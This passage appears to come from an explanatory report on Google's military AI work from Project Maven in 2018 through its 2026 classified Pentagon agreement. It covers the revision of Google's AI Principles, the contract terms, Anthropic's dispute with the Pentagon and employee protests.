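None of this growth looked certain in 2018. Google's withdrawal caused frustration, distress and even anger inside the Pentagon, five sources told the Center for Public Integrity. An internal memo sent to roughly 50 defense officials on 28 June admitted that "we have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". The memo warned that the Pentagon would fall behind its adversaries if it could not win over the experts it needed.

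More than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over the work, but Pentagon officials worried about quality because they thought the best AI engineers worked at companies like Google. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, said the military would go ahead anyway but might have to pay "somebody who is far less capable", whose mistakes could put troops in danger.

Some officials called Google unpatriotic. In November 2018, General Joe Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about companies that tried hard to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work for the US military. He argued that sharing intellectual property in China amounted to sharing it with the Chinese military. Google had been experimenting with a censored search engine for China, though Pichai told Congress in December that the company had no plans to launch it there.

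The Pentagon also tried to be more persuasive. It set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under Shanahan, with disaster response as its first major project. It asked the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that Schmidt had led, to develop ethical principles for military AI and to hear from critics. The controversy also led officials to suspend, at least temporarily, their discussions about whether to make it clearer to the military's own engineers that Pentagon policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

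### Did the delay cost lives in Kabul?

In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The military had not used Maven in the strike. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance, writing on LinkedIn that the ten would have been alive if the effort to put AI on military drone feeds had not been delayed. His claim is a more specific version of Lynch's warning and a serious accusation against the employees who protested.

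It is hard to show that Google's departure caused a long delay. Xnor.ai took over the algorithms when Google left in 2019, and Microsoft's subcontract began the same year. Apple's decision in early 2020 interrupted the work more clearly, but by then Maven had other suppliers. The project also had many problems unrelated to Google. Its algorithms were difficult to connect to old military systems, and many potential users did not want them. Some of the military volunteers who labeled the training images scrawled expletives on them, and the labeling was so poor that the team had to turn to commercial firms. Google's engineers might have solved some of these problems sooner, but nobody has estimated how much their departure delayed the project.

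The software would also have had to notice something that people missed, which it could sometimes do. During one early raid, an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. That error rate is not a reliable guide to how the models would have done in Kabul, because they had presumably improved by 2021 and Afghanistan was familiar ground for them. Still, the failures in Ukraine six months later are a reason not to assume they would have done well.

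Even a correct detection might not have prevented the strike. Object detection can mark a person or a vehicle but cannot establish whether the person is a civilian. If the software had marked more people near the target, a commander might have held fire or might have taken them for fighters.

A Google engineer who had opposed the contract had a broader objection. She told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus thinks her complaint, taken literally, is easy to dispute, since AI could spot civilians whom people overlook. The Maven team member does name a case, but in the passage Kraus quotes he does not explain what the software would have shown the people who ordered the strike. Kraus also accepts that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes. A military that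 hits ten times as many targets in a day could kill more civilians in total even if each strike is less likely to hit the wrong people.

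## How Google returned to military AI

### From JEDI to a shared cloud contract

Google withdrew from the JEDI competition in October 2018, four months after it published the AI Principles. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that parts of the contract required government security certifications it did not have. The Pentagon planned to choose a single supplier, and Google said it would have bid for parts of the work if several companies could have shared the contract.

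Google would have struggled to win JEDI anyway because it lacked some certifications, and its AI principles did not clearly rule out the contract. But its ethical worry was reasonable, because the Pentagon's only cloud supplier would have had little control over what ran on its machines.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which it divided among several companies. Google won a share in December 2022, according to The Next Web. The contract is worth up to $9 billion across all the suppliers. Google's 2018 exclusions on four uses of AI still applied to its part of the work.

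In 2024, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations, TIME reported. Google's cloud business was selling AI developed inside DeepMind, and the signers believed that supplying it to militaries engaged in warfare broke Google's own rules.

### What changed in the AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI Principles that dropped its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google now promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

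The 2018 text already called for weighing benefits against risks, in its first objective, on being socially beneficial, and in its first exclusion, on technologies likely to cause overall harm. But its bans on weapons and surveillance applied regardless of the benefits. Under the new text, Google can accept a weapons project if it judges the benefits large enough.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He later told an interviewer that "the world's become a much more dangerous place", that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also said the principles had not changed, because their fundamental idea had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh harms.

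Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who resigned in 2026, disagrees. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that a principle is something you commit to in advance so that you cannot talk yourself out of it later. A company that promises only to decide each case as it comes up can never break its promise.

Turner is right that the change was substantial, and Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed is hard to defend. Hassabis made a better argument in *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind that Turner quotes. He said that people who write "bright-line principles" years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. The 2018 wording is difficult to apply even to Maven, which supports his point. But his argument justifies redrawing the lines, which is less than Google did when it removed them.

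Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that another motive was the company's fear that the Trump administration would treat it badly if it would not make weapons. He said he had no inside information.

### The July 2025 award

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The official announcements were vague. The best account of the terms is The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet sued to obtain.

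The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The companies would provide their best language models, and the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and give them test data for military tasks. One stated aim was to refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

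Google also agreed to inform the Pentagon's AI strategy, to brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". All four companies would forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products.

This work was much closer to Maven than to renting out computers, since Google was again adapting AI for a military customer. None of the 2018 exclusions still applied. The papers do not prove that Google agreed to build weapons, because an autonomous system can be an unarmed drone or software, and the government redacted much of the detail.

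The Intercept also found no section on oversight in the papers released for Google. OpenAI's amended contract of February 2026 has one, but the government fully redacted it. The difference is weak evidence that Google accepted less oversight, because OpenAI's amendment covers classified networks and the government had not yet released Google's equivalent.

Pentagon staff were meanwhile starting to use Google's models in their ordinary office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI portal for its staff, with Gemini as the first model. The portal had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). In March 2026 Google added Gemini agents, which can carry out multistep tasks, for use on unclassified systems. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August,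 according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

### The drone contest that Google left

Google still turned down some military work. It was among the successful entrants in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. On 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting its entry, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to a report that Turner quotes, Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

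Google had dropped its published ban on weapons a year earlier, so the review apparently stopped the project without relying on such a ban. Turner accepts this as a sign that Google's ethics process sometimes works, but points out that reviewers need to know what a project is for. A contest to build drone swarms has an obvious purpose, but when a customer can use a general-purpose model for anything lawful, and does so in secret, Google's reviewers have no specific use to assess.

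### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's doubts about Google

By then, the Pentagon was pressing its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" terms. According to Turner, a 9 January memo gave them 180 days to do so. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to remove its products and bar their use in defense work.

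The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block authorized uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

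In September, before a final ruling, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). That included removing Claude from the Maven Smart System, where Google's classified agreement would allow the Pentagon to use Gemini.

Some Pentagon officials distrusted Google as a replacement because it had left Maven. The New York Times reported this in March 2026, citing two people familiar with the discussions, in an article that Turner quotes. The officials' doubts grew when Google employees, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. A former official said some in the administration worried Google might agree to broad military use of its AI and then "bow out again".

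### What Google accepted in April 2026

Google signed the classified agreement on 27 April as an amendment to its existing Pentagon contract, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information first reported the main terms, and neither side has published the full text.

The Pentagon is allowed to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The Jerusalem Post noted that the military uses classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The permission therefore covers far more than marking objects in drone video.

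In the agreement, the parties state that the AI is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Fortune that this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, domestic mass surveillance would be acceptable with appropriate human oversight.

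Even if this wording were binding, it would restrict Google less than the 2018 principles did. In 2018, Google ruled out weapons whether or not a person controlled them, and its surveillance rule was not limited to the United States.

The word "lawful" may also rule out less than it seems to. Legal experts told Fortune that US agencies can buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Autonomous weapons are a less immediate concern. A DeepMind researcher said models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried that the contract would set a precedent for later systems.

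Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions. When the government asks, Google must also help adjust the safety settings and filters that make its models refuse certain requests. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, understood this to mean that Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

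Google may not be able to see how the military uses Gemini. The company described the arrangement as API access, which normally means that customers send requests to the provider's servers, where the provider can check them for misuse. Turner thinks that description is misleading. Classified systems must be isolated from the commercial cloud, so Turner guesses that Gemini runs on machines with no connection to Google. The "Group of Nine" engineers had refused to build a similar separation in 2018.

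### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

Legal experts who spoke to Fortune thought Google had accepted weaker limits than OpenAI, which signed a classified agreement in February. Bullock said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

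OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), while Google promised to change its safety filter settings on request.

Judging by what is public, Google gave up more than OpenAI did, but this comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract and Bullock warned that other clauses might undo its assurances. Two documents obtained by The Intercept show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision.

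### Google's defense of the agreement

Google said in a statement that it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). It argued that offering its commercial models on "industry-standard" terms was a responsible way to provide that support. In a memo, it told staff that it "proudly" works with the military and plans to continue.

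The appeal to industry standards was only partly convincing when Google signed. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" terms, but OpenAI says it kept control of its filters. The argument became stronger days later, on 1 May, when the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, according to DW. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* lists eight because it includes Oracle.

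Google could also point to the risk of refusing, which the treatment of Anthropic had made very clear. Turner thinks there was a middle course. In a 25-page proposal, Turner suggested that Google require human control over each use of force, forbid untargeted AI profiling, and ask for the government's legal reasoning whenever the government wanted "all lawful use". Hassabis referred the proposal to senior policy staff on or soon after 1 April, but Turner never received their assessment.

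Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such terms, and argues that Google could then have declined the deal. Google therefore probably had to choose between signing something close to the Pentagon's terms and accepting the consequences of refusing. It is much larger than Anthropic and might have withstood those consequences better, but it also had more government business to lose.

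### Why employees had less leverage than in 2018

Employees started objecting well before Google signed. In late February, about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division petitioned Dean to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". They asked for less than the employees who wanted Google out of "the business of war" in 2018. According to the New York Times, many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the group left that out of the petition to improve its chances.

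In a later letter, employees went further and asked Pichai to reject all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on 27 April, the same day Google signed the agreement. More than 600 employees had signed the letter by then, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

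By early May the letter had around 1,000 signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune. The 2018 letter had at least four times as many, when Google had far fewer employees. Support in 2026 was still considerable inside DeepMind, which builds Gemini. UK staff there voted in May to seek a union (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

Fewer people are known to have resigned. Three had publicly linked their departures to Google's military contracts by the end of October, compared with about a dozen in 2018:

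- Turner left DeepMind after Google signed the classified agreement.
- René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, decided to leave in June. Collins (2026) quoted him in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*.
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

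Others may have left quietly, so three is a minimum. Turner had tried a different kind of pressure, reasoning that Google would care more about losing one or two irreplaceable people than about losing 100 engineers. The plan depended on Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean stayed at Google. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but has no direct evidence.

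Organizing had also become harder. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google had closed its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that spread news of the project in 2018. In Fortune's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, she said Google had learned from the protest. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the new agreement because Google never clearly announced it. Employees could still use some forums, and more than 125 people reacted with a heart to a message Turner posted in a DeepMind channel.

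The job market had changed too. Tech companies had been laying people off, and Laura Nolan said the companies hoped AI might even replace engineers. In 2018 the protesters could warn that Maven would make it harder for Google to hire. That warning is weaker when Google wants fewer engineers, although it still applies to the few top AI researchers whom every lab wants.

Competition and government pressure probably mattered at least as much. Employees who opposed Maven asked Google to give up a $15 million contract and some business it hoped to win. In 2026, employees wanted the company to refuse terms that two rivals had accepted, just after the government had punished another company for refusing them.

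Employees also had less work to refuse with Gemini than with Maven, which required engineers to build a custom system. Some who objected to Maven could refuse to work on it. Gemini was already a commercial product, and the engineers who improve it for ordinary customers also improve what the Pentagon can use.
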